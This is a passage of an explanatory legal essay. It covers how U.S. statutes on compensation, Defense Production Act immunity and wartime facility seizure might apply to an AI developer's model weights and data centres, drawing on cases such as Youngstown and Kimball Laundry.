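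An inventor under a secrecy order can claim compensation for the damage it causes and for any government use of the invention. The U.S. Code's *Right to compensation* section (35 U.S.C. 183) grants that right only once the patent office says it would otherwise grant the patent. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Courts have required proof of actual loss, which is difficult for someone who was never allowed to sell the invention. Nestor notes that the House committee that investigated secrecy orders in 1980 called the right "more illusory than real". Secrecy does not always prevent a trial, and in *Halpern v. United States* (1958) an appeals court let the inventor of a way to evade radar pursue his claim behind closed doors.

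If the government took a developer's weights, the developer could claim compensation. Courts generally measure what the owner lost, not what the government gained. If the Pentagon copied a model, kept the copy secure and used it only for its own work, the developer might have lost little more than one customer's fees. If the copy leaked, the loss could approach the value of the whole model. A court would struggle to estimate that risk in advance, and the claim would probably take years.

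Whether the owner of computing capacity is compensated could depend on the form of the order. When the Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court required payment for the temporary loss of its customers as well as for the use of the building (*Kimball Laundry*, 1949). A developer whose data centre the government occupied could make a similar claim. But in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court refused compensation to gold mines that the government had ordered to close to free workers and equipment for more essential mines. The government had not taken possession of the gold mines. An allocation order that capped training runs would look more like *Central Eureka*.

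### Immunity for broken contracts

Section 4557 protects a company from damages and penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Defense Production Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

Complying under protest is fairly safe for a developer. Suppose it moves 30 units of computing capacity from a bank to the Pentagon, and a judge cancels the order two months later. The bank cannot recover damages from the developer for those two months. If the developer had refused a valid order, it would have kept the bank's business but risked prosecution. A company with no strong objection therefore has good reason to comply with an order while challenging it.

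The protection may also cover informal requests. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an aircraft maker had delivered airliners late because it put military work first during the Vietnam War. The Fifth Circuit held that the law could excuse delays caused by officials' informal pressure as well as by rated orders. A developer would still be wise to ask for a formal order, since it has to show that the government's demand caused the delay, rather than the developer's own choices.

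In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that section 4557 gives companies immunity but does not require the government to reimburse their losses. The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, had tried to recover the cost of settling veterans' claims. The immunity covers only orders under the Defense Production Act, so a developer that cuts off a foreign customer because of an export order has to rely on its contract or on general law. A court in Germany or Japan does not have to apply an American immunity.

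### Two powers to take over a facility

Two statutes outside the Defense Production Act allow the government to take over a facility, and neither expires with that act.

The first is the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* section (50 U.S.C. 3816), part of the 1948 military draft law. It does not require a war or an emergency. Under the April 2026 text, the president can order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised the government to procure exclusively for the armed forces, or for the old Atomic Energy Commission. The company must put the order ahead of all others as the president directs. If it fails to deliver on time, or to supply the kind, quality or quantity ordered, the president may take "immediate possession" of its plant, mine or other facility and have an agency run it, but must pay fair compensation or rent. A company officer who wilfully refuses to prioritise or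 fill the order commits a felony punishable by up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

If an order requires payments of more than $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of continuous session, during which either house can pass a resolution of disapproval. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to eight times that threshold. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single house cannot veto executive action in this way, but the notice and waiting requirements may still bind the president. The end of a Congress normally restarts the count, so an official who gave notice in early December 2026 would probably have to wait until at least March 2027. The official might try several smaller orders, though a court could treat them as an evasion.

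The second power applies only when the country is at war or war is imminent. It is now 10 U.S.C. 4882, though older works cite it as section 2538, its number before Congress renumbered it. The August 2025 text of the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section lets the president order "necessary products or materials" from any company that makes or could make them. If the company refuses, he can seize a plant that is equipped, or could readily be converted, to make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". The section sets no dollar threshold or waiting period, and the department placing the order decides what price is reasonable. Anyone who fails to comply faces up to three years in prison, and the text does not require the failure to be wilful.

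The war condition may already be met. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, and the conflict was continuing in October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Congress does not appear to have declared war, and courts have sometimes read "time of war" in military law to require a declaration. But the statute also applies when war is imminent, so it seems to depend more on events than on a formal vote. Trump has so far used gentler methods, invoking the Defense Production Act to offer oil companies financial incentives when the war contributed to fuel shortages.

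### The steel mills

In April 1952, when a strike threatened to close most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War, President Truman had two seizure statutes available: the 1948 law and the Defense Production Act's since-lapsed requisition power. On 8 April he instead relied on his own constitutional authority to order his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills. The government later told the Supreme Court that the Defense Production Act's procedure was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis.

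The companies sued immediately. One judge refused them an emergency order on 9 April. Another granted an injunction at the end of the month, but an appeals court suspended it. On 2 June, after the government had held the mills for 55 days, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*.

Two of the separate opinions are especially useful to a developer. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Justice Tom Clark thought a president might have some emergency power of his own but had to follow any procedure Congress had provided. He noted that the government had not tried to use the 1948 law. A president who sent officials into a developer's data centre without first placing an order under one of the surviving statutes would face the same objection.

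If Congress has authorised a taking, the owner can usually get only money, but a judge can order the government to return property seized without that authorisation, as happened with the mills in *Youngstown*. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret therefore has more to gain from showing that a seizure was unauthorised than from disputing the compensation.

### Whether the words fit an AI developer

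Neither statute mentions services, a word Congress did include in Title I of the Defense Production Act. A court might therefore conclude that access to a model over the internet falls outside these two laws, which cover only articles, materials, products and supplies. *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) gives some support for a narrow reading of "articles". In that case, a divided panel of the Federal Circuit held that the word in a tariff law meant material things and did not cover digital models of teeth sent electronically.

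The government could avoid part of that difficulty by ordering servers with the model already installed, since servers are clearly physical objects. It would still have to show that Congress had authorised it to buy them exclusively for the armed forces. A version such as Claude Gov might qualify if the order covered copies for military use alone, but the public chatbot probably would not. Section 4882 does not require exclusive military use, and its phrase "necessary supplies" is broad enough that a wartime court might read it to include software.

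A data centre is easier to describe as a "facility" than as a manufacturing "plant". The closest historical dispute concerned the retailer Montgomery Ward, which President Roosevelt seized in December 1944 under a wartime law covering facilities equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of useful goods. A district judge ruled that a shop and mail-order business did not produce anything. The Seventh Circuit disagreed and read "production" to include distribution, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside after the government returned the property. The case shows that judges can read these words broadly in wartime, but it does not require later courts to do so.

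Data centre ownership could be a bigger obstacle to seizure than the wording of the statutes. Section 3816 lets the president seize a facility of the company that refused his order, and section 4882 applies to a plant whose owner or operator has refused. Anthropic serves Claude partly from other companies' clouds. If Anthropic refused an order, the president could not simply take an Amazon data centre, because Amazon would not have refused one. A developer that owns its data centres, such as Google, would be a clearer target.

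Not every refusal would justify a seizure. Section 3816 lists failures of priority, timing, kind, quality, quantity and price. A developer that delivered its standard model on time with its usual usage policy could argue that it had committed none of these failures. The government would have to argue that a model without the policy was a different "kind" of article, which is close to admitting that it had demanded a new product.

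### What a seizure would produce

Steel production continued under Truman's seizure because almost everyone kept working. Sawyer asked the companies' presidents to manage the mills for the government, and the union had called off its strike. At an AI company, the engineers themselves might object. Neither statute can make them stay, and section 3816 expressly keeps employment and safety laws in force at a seized facility.

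Officials who took a data centre without its staff would have the building, the chips and possibly encrypted copies of the weights. They would still need the keys, the software that runs the model across thousands of chips, and people who understood both. Engineers from a cloud company or a rival developer could probably get an existing model working, given time. They would find it much harder to continue an interrupted training run or build a successor, because much of the knowledge needed is in unfinished code and the heads of the people who had left. Without further improvement, the model would soon fall behind its competitors.

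Seized servers might also be running models for hospitals and banks. The government would have to keep serving those customers or cut them off, and it would hold machines containing their private data. The power to operate a facility for military production gives it no obvious right to read that data, or to copy the model weights and run them elsewhere.

For most purposes, officials would have easier options than seizure. The Pentagon already runs copies of Claude that Anthropic cannot reach or switch off, and it can place rated orders with cloud companies for more computing capacity. Seizure would be most useful if a developer owned a large share of the country's advanced chips and refused to sell access to them in a war. The government would then want the machines more than the model, and could bring in another developer's staff to use them.
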